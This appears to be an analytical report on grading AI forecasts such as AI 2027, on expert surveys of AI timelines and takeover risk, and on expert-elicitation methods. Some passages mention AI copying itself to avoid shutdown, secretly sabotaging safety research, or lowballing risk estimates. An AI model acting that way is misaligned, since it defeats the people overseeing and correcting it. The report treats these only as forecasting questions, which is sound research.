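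Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast the same ten events, and seven of them happen. Anna gives all ten a 70% chance and gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Ben gives 90% to the seven that happen and 10% to the three that don't, and scores 0.01. He is slightly too cautious, since all his 90% events happen, but his forecasts are far more useful. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, split the score into calibration and *refinement* (skill at sorting events that will happen from events that won't).

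One outcome tells us little about whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because events with a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten. But it can change how much we should trust one forecaster relative to another. If Anna gave an event a 10% chance and Ben gave it 40%, someone who trusted them equally beforehand should favour Ben by 80 to 20 if it happens, but Anna by only 60 to 40 if it doesn't.

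### The authors' grades for AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 themselves. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central than other measures, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories. This gave 58–66% depending on the method, or roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

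The choice made their forecast look worse, and it affects the projected date of takeoff. In the scenario, takeoff begins in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. At 84%, it would begin in May 2027.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
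| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | the curve the team shared | 66% of that curve's pace |
| The same | a typical run of the model that reaches the scenario's dates | 104% of that run's pace |

The last two rows use the same measurements but differ because of the faulty chart for which Lifland apologised. The 104% is the fairer test of the model, but the 66% is the relevant figure for anyone who planned around the published chart.

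The worst result was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research, which scored 17%. In an exchange about that score on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors replied that the team had mostly changed its mind about the starting level of uplift, not its rate of growth. When *AI 2027* came out, METR had not yet published the trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. The AI Futures Project now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about what it had previously estimated for early 2025. That estimate puts real progress more than half a year behind the scenario on the quantity that the rest of the scenario depends on.

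Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment to calculate that AI-driven acceleration was five months *ahead* of the scenario. A swing that large could mean that AI's contribution rose sharply in 2026, or that nobody can measure that contribution well enough to grade a forecast of it. The disputes over METR's evidence make the second explanation hard to rule out.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July, after a preliminary look at new data. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* then gave a range of 70–90%. The team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025 from that regrading. Some of the change from February may therefore come from using a different list of questions.

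The plot has been only partly accurate so far. The authors thought its account of coding automation in early 2026 was very accurate, but they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects by the middle of the year, as it does in the story. They also judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had weaker security than the fictional OpenBrain, and that the leading American companies were within two months of each other, rather than three to nine months apart as in the story.

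The forecasters had a conflict of interest in grading their own predictions, but they were harsher than at least one outsider. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a blog post from autumn 2025, put reality about one month behind the scenario. Losing one month in six means progress at about 83% of the predicted pace. The forecasters also published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and its result, so a sceptic can redo the averages.

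The results are less complete for the most similar forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade.

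### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Much of the trust in Kokotajlo comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the story's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. (The post's total row gives eight and six for the last two categories, which is an adding error.) Accuracy fell each year, from seven out of nine fully right for 2022 to five out of ten for 2023 and seven out of 16 for 2024.

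Some of Kokotajlo's correct predictions were hard to make. He wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the grader counted this among the most impressive predictions. Every prediction that failed was at least speculative when he made it. The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo predicted technology better than society and, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do.

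The grades are rough, since the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to these predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check his calibration. Selection bias is probably a bigger problem, because many people wrote about AI's future in 2021 and readers are most likely to grade an essay that already looks prescient.

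Kokotajlo revisited the essay in an interview with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). He had foreseen that models would write notes to themselves before answering, and that AI assistants would arrive in earnest in 2026, though he said he had "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Three other predictions did not happen as he described: a flood of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate political camps, and agents trained on games such as Diplomacy.

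Collier suggested that people with short timelines underestimate how long physical things take, citing his own expectation that new chip factories would ease the shortage by 2024. Kokotajlo called this a myth, pointing out that he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and that the number was already in the billions. That is a good answer about software, which people can adopt without building anything, but it doesn't help much with the robot build-up in *AI 2027*, which depends on factories. His errors about politics are also a reason for caution on the fifth link, whether anyone would stop a takeover.

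### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its authors' earlier median forecasts for AGI (roughly, TED-AI). Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Both men then moved their medians later for most of a year before moving them earlier again, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

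| Forecast made | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | TED-AI, Kokotajlo | TED-AI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
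| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |
| November 2026 | – | – | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Newspapers made the delay look larger than it was. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared 2027, previously the most likely year, with results from the new model, and presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median moved by about two and a half years.

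A sympathetic reader will see forecasters who changed their minds in both directions as the evidence changed, and who gave their reasons. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited revised METR measurements, results for three new models, and a faster estimated doubling time for time horizons. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone accounts for about six months, or over a third of his revision.

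Both authors shifted their forecasts later several times in a row and then earlier several times in a row, which a less sympathetic reader may take as a sign that each step was too small. People who use evidence well cannot predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they would make it immediately. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the wider rush to revise in November. He thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving.

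If a forecaster is well calibrated, the squared changes in their probability p should on average add up to the uncertainty they remove, measured as p(1 − p). Suppose someone's chance of TED-AI before 2028 goes from 45% to 20% and then to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.25² + 0.30² ≈ 0.15, but the uncertainty has gone from 0.2475 to 0.25, so these large revisions have removed no uncertainty overall. One such history could be due to chance. The AI Futures Project's history is also hard to test this way because its forecasts since August have assumed development at full speed, which makes the dates earlier for reasons unrelated to evidence.

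The November surprise is easier to score. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up of 1.7 from AI had a probability of less than 4%. If the probability had been 20% in a rival model, this result would favour the rival by at least five to one. But METR's finding is an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, in which case AI's part would be about 1.2.

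On balance, the revisions look honest, but the medians are too unstable to use for deciding the length of a lease. The early end of each forecast has been more useful. In August, the three authors' median dates for an automated coder were more than two years apart, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows that all three gave at least a 10% chance of one arriving by June 2027. A planner who only needed to know whether the chance was at least 10% would have got the same answer from any of the three.

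### Superforecasters, experts and sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk also included shorter-range questions. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
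|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. Multiplying the probabilities in each column as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Treating the results as a single surprise, using the average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for superforecasters, favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The true weight lies somewhere between these two ratios.

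Green technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group predicted. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

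Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. This offers some support for the AI Futures Project's practice of extending trends, at least over a few years.

Extending a trend works only if the forecaster has the right growth rate. Ajeya Cotra's earlier model, which estimated AI timelines by comparison with the human brain, came close on spending and chip prices. But it put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%, according to an assessment by Scott Alexander that a reader quotes in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading. Over five years, efficiency grows about 4-fold at 30% a year and about 240-fold at 200%. This one input made the model's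 forecast far too slow, and Cotra had said it was the input she was least sure of.

Forecasters can also overestimate progress. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the best model reached 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts, so this error counts against them more than against people with longer timelines.

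Sceptics who gave dates have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, as Marcus did on research agents and Lunt on scientific breakthroughs. A more moderate doubter did better. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that events would clearly refute Anthropic's prediction by the middle of 2027, which remains unresolved. It also predicted that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering about twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not on tasks that take a company's engineer a full day. If METR is right about Anthropic, the first estimate was too low. The second may have been too high, since OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated tasks lasting two to four hours. Redwood Research later reported that the author had also underestimated AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks, expecting it to be 4 times METR's when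 it was about 20 times.

### From short-run accuracy to takeover

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. People who did well on benchmarks and hydrogen prices hold both high and low estimates of catastrophe, so planners can't settle the question of existential risk by adopting the view of the most accurate forecasters.

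Tetlock and colleagues offer rare evidence on forecasts that run for decades. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Specialists did better than others on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better), and beat a rule that predicted no change. They did about as well as others on borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

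This gives some reason to trust people's long-range forecasts on subjects where their knowledge already improves their short-range ones. It also counts against the common suspicion that people who study dangers for a living exaggerate them. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that nuclear specialists would raise too many false alarms, because alarm makes their subject seem important. Specialists and non-specialists both overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less.

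However, the study is a weak guide to takeover. It had only 13 forecasters in the first round and 34 in the second, and they answered quickly. They also had to choose probabilities in steps of 10%, so 65% of the answers were zero. The dispute over AI takeover is largely about whether the yearly risk is 10%, 1% or 0.1%, and steps of 10% cannot distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

Tetlock and colleagues chose events that were neither very rare nor very common. They also rescored the forecasts as though history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon by 2022, the specialists would have scored even better. If a nuclear war had broken out by then, their advantage would have disappeared. So even 25 years of results can depend on whether one unlikely catastrophe happened.

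The score for a takeover forecast would come too late to use, and forecasts of some earlier steps are also hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that examined old long-range forecasts, warned that even a precise forecast may be uncheckable if the necessary information is private, as it could be for a superhuman AI researcher. Another reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading pointed out that they graded predictions about benchmarks and revenue but not claims about alignment, because nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

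Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools negotiate bets, agreeing in advance which events would favour each side and by how much. For example, Christiano and a sceptic could each state the chance that an AI company will report, by the end of 2027, that one of its models secretly sabotaged safety research. If Christiano said 40% and the sceptic 5%, a confirmed report would favour Christiano's view of the AIs' goals by eight to one, and the planner would have that result in time to use it.

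## What experts say and how to ask them

Bets like that can take a year or more to settle, which is too long for a board that votes next month. The board can instead consult existing expert surveys or put its own questions to a small panel. Estimates in published surveys of when human-level AI will arrive range from the 2040s to the next century, and much of that range depends on how the researchers worded the question.

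### Surveys about dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. The survey went to people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, two years after the survey.

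Some respondents forecast when *high-level machine intelligence* would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast *full automation of labour*, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption by employers. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

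Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so a gap of 69 years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations makes little sense. Grace and colleagues could not explain it. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have reminded people of obstacles.

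The question format also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. The other half got fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probability group and 34 years away in the fixed-date group. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. The 2047 date is therefore partly a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

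The same respondents doubted a fast takeoff but did not dismiss it. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers given between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for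 superforecasters.

Quoting 2050 by itself leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Combining the two medians gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Interpolating between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, that would be in about 2057.

These results also don't show that experts moved their dates later between 2023 and 2026. The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which makes AGI easier to reach, but adds a price limit and a vote. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probability curves, while the institute reported the median person's answer.

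The 2026 panel answered about six months before METR published its November assessment of Anthropic, and one of the panel's short-range forecasts had nearly been reached before the poll closed. When the poll opened, the best AI had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the poll still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. A planner should treat 2050 as the view of experts who had not seen the November evidence, and nobody has yet shown how much that evidence would change their forecasts.

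### Surveys about risk

Grace and colleagues also put three versions of a question about extinction to different groups of respondents. Two more recent surveys cover shorter periods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 specialists on 24 kinds of AI risk, collected between September and November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

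| Survey | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none stated | median 5%, mean 16% |
| Grace and colleagues | the same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | none stated | median 10%, mean 19% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | median 5%, mean 14% |
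| Saeri and colleagues | misaligned AI causes more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | five years | mean about 17%, or 9% with cost-effective precautions |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, if AI progress is slow | to 2030 | median 0.08% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same, if AI progress is rapid | to 2030 | median 1% |
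| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same, if AI progress is rapid | to 2100 | median 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe, much as adding a detail did in the "Linda the bank teller" problem.

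The 17% and 0.08% estimates cover almost the same years but very different events. One bad cyberattack could cause a $100 billion loss, while killing a tenth of humanity means more than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few high answers can pull far above the typical answer. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the means were two to three times the medians.

None of these questions is quite about takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute's question would include a plague that terrorists designed with AI, but not a takeover in which AIs killed few people. Differences in what was asked may explain some of the gap between the experts' 1% by 2030 and Christiano's 10% within a year, but probably not all of it, since his figure covers a much shorter period.

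A planner needs the chance of rapid progress to turn the institute's conditional answers into a single probability. When the panel launched in 2025, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later pick each of three scenarios, then reported the answers in a way that made them look like the chance of each scenario. Someone certain that 25% of the panel would pick "rapid" should answer 25%, even if they think there is no chance that most of the panel will. The institute corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers including titotal objected.

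Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when they first saw example odds for other rare events. Before asking anyone to choose between 1% and 0.01%, an organisation should show them familiar risks of both sizes.

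### Who counts as an expert on takeover

The five links in the takeover argument belong to different professions, from machine learning to emergency planning, but the surveys did not recruit separately for each link or select people for their understanding of how an AI might take control. Grace and colleagues required a recent paper at a leading AI venue. Saeri and colleagues required two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. In *Wave 2* (2025) of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

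Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the questions are worded. In the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In Grace and colleagues' survey, only 38% gave 10% or more. Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Thinking about the risk may have made them more worried, or people who were already worried may have chosen to think about it more.

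Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Some participants nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. This is a reason to be careful with their 17%, though it doesn't show what the right figure is.

An organisation that recruits its own panel could therefore choose people for each link and ask them only about that link. They will still need a briefing on AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, where participants said that people with both deep knowledge of a field and enough understanding of AI are very rare.

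### Bringing the two sides together

If experts disagreed only because they had not heard each other's arguments, a long conversation should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by having 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read, forecast and argue online for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

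| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change in the concerned group had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle.

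The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps but said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence that would persuade one group might not persuade the other.

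The groups agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one severe outcome from AI, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These four disagreements closely match the last four of the five links. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

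The experiment has weaknesses as a test of persuasion. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and others in the Effective Altruism community recommended the concerned participants, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The groups therefore differed in profession and social circle as well as opinion. The definition of "existential catastrophe" was also limited to extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years, so a takeover that left people alive in a working economy would not have counted.

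Researchers who work with their opponents often fail to converge. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects in general, about 34% of participants reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Since 80 hours of work did not produce agreement on takeover, an organisation should not expect a two-day workshop to do so.

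### Four ways to run a panel

*Structured expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates, designed to limit biases such as deference to the most senior person.

In the *Delphi method*, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, each expert answers privately. A facilitator then sends everyone the spread of answers with anonymous reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three such rounds, one a month, and 214 of their 272 participants completed all three.

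The *IDEA protocol* adds a conversation. Its name stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the limits.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the group its answers and concentrates on the largest disagreements.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
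4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines them, usually with equal weights.

According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. It isn't meant to produce consensus. Experts discussing "AI takeover" might well spend the first hour on what the term means.

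Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the facilitator has to convert their ranges to the same level. Suppose someone's best guess is 4%, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 2% and 10%. To get a 90% range, the facilitator can multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which gives limits of 1% and 13%.

The *Sheffield framework*, developed by statisticians at the University of Sheffield, aims for one answer from the group. The experts first agree on a written summary of the evidence. Each then privately gives a median and quartiles, and the facilitator draws a curve for each person. After discussing their differences, the group agrees on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to all of them. The facilitator tells the group what this curve implies, such as a 5% chance of a date before 2028, and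 the group adjusts the curve until it accepts the implications. This suits an analyst who needs one distribution for a model. A board also needs to see the private curves, because the agreed one may hide a deep split.

Roger Cooke's *classical model* tests the experts before combining their answers. They answer *seed questions*, to which the facilitator knows the answers or soon will, by giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. These create four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If the actual shares are s₁ to s₄ and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the mismatch over N questions is

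I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is roughly the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × I. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is a poor explanation for the expert's errors.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges. The score for one question is Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that bin i covers. The facilitator averages this score over all the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and is zero if calibration is below a chosen minimum.

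### Equal weights and earned weights

Suppose a ministry asks three security specialists for the chance that a cyberattack will shut down its payroll for a week this year. The specialists have already answered 20 seed questions about past attacks, and the minimum calibration score is 0.05.

| | Dana | Farah | Erik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed answers in the four bins | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
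| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Final weight | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Chance of a shutdown | 2% | 5% | 30% |

Equal weights give (2 + 5 + 30) ÷ 3, or about 12%. Performance weights give 0.69 × 2 + 0.31 × 5, or about 3%. Erik gave the narrowest ranges, but the truth fell outside them eight times in 20, instead of the expected two or so. The lower figure is better if skill at judging past attacks carries over to this one, which is plausible because the seed questions and the real question have the same subject.

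The evidence for performance weights is fairly good but limited. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) cite Abigail Colson and Cooke's review of 33 professional studies. Colson and Cooke set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplies calibration by information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did slightly better on calibration alone. Cooke helped test his own method, and the seed questions are a substitute for the questions clients pay to have answered, whose true answers often never become known.

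*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the options for many other choices and reported new experiments, but found little empirical support for recommendations on almost any of them. It still advised choosing people who know the subject over people trained in probability, and asking about quantities they might observe directly. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, found that experts were more consistent but less certain after group discussion. Greater uncertainty can be an improvement if the experts began overconfident.

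### Morgan's warnings

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run elicitations for decades, writes in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014) that careful elicitation can be a valuable addition to other evidence. But he warns that on some topics no expert knows enough to make an informed prediction. A facilitator can always find people willing to give a number, and a good procedure will not make their guesses better informed.

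Morgan also warns against relying only on words such as "likely" and against ignoring overconfidence. He wants organisers to test and revise their questions several times before using them. He says an organisation should use elicitation only when the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision, not as a cheap substitute for research.

By that standard, a ministry should not convene a panel to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers if it can measure this in its own offices. It might reasonably convene one to judge how its suppliers would cope if a government suddenly restricted access to leading models, because it has to plan for that before anyone can know the answer.

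### What carries over to takeover

Recent elicitations on AI risk have mostly covered crime. In the 2025 benchmark study, cybersecurity experts saw the hardest test task that a hypothetical AI could solve, then estimated the chance that a criminal group using that AI would successfully develop and deploy malware. The researchers repeated this with harder tasks to link test scores to probabilities. In December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended the approach to whole attacks. For one ransomware model alone, each of the nine experts had to give 50 sets of estimates with reasons, covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability.

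That workload would be hard to justify for takeover forecasts, because experts have much less evidence to draw on. Cybersecurity has incident records and a shared catalogue of the steps in an attack. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent catalogue and no historical analogues. They warn that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. A takeover model with 50 inputs may therefore be no better than one with five.

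Organisers can use private first answers, written reasons, precise definitions and a second round for takeover forecasts, because none of these requires a known answer. They can only partly weight experts by performance, because that requires seed questions whose answers can be checked. They can write these questions about AI research, such as next quarter's time horizons or the share of research tasks that agents complete, but writing 20 about AIs' long-term goals or their ability to seize power is much harder.

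On current evidence, it would be a mistake to use the first kind of question to set weights for the second. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. If Erik had done badly on benchmark forecasts, that would be a reason to discount his predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher, but not his view of whether such AI would obey.

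Conditional questions are a more promising use of experts' limited time. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted AI acceleration and its effects on society, assuming various hypothetical results. An organisation could similarly ask, "If an independent assessor found that AI had tripled the pace of research at two companies, what would you then think of each link?" The answers would show in advance which news ought to matter.

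Some researchers now use language models in place of a human panel, which is quick and cheap. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but worry about circularity, because the systems giving the estimates have the same design as those being assessed. The problem is acute for takeover forecasts, because an AI with its own goals might have a reason to give a low estimate, and there are too few known answers to tell whether it has done so.

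### When to average

Averaging forecasts works best when people answer the same question and make different mistakes. If nine experts' errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical error by two-thirds. If shared training and arguments give the errors a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it by only about a quarter. Adding more people from the same circle then helps little, and one engineer or diplomat with a different background may help more.

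Averages become misleading when experts fall into separate camps. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment ended at 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average is 10%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%. Few people in either group would defend either number, and the sixfold difference comes entirely from the choice of averaging method. A board that saw only "10%" would mistake a dispute about whether AI will stay controllable for a consensus forecast.

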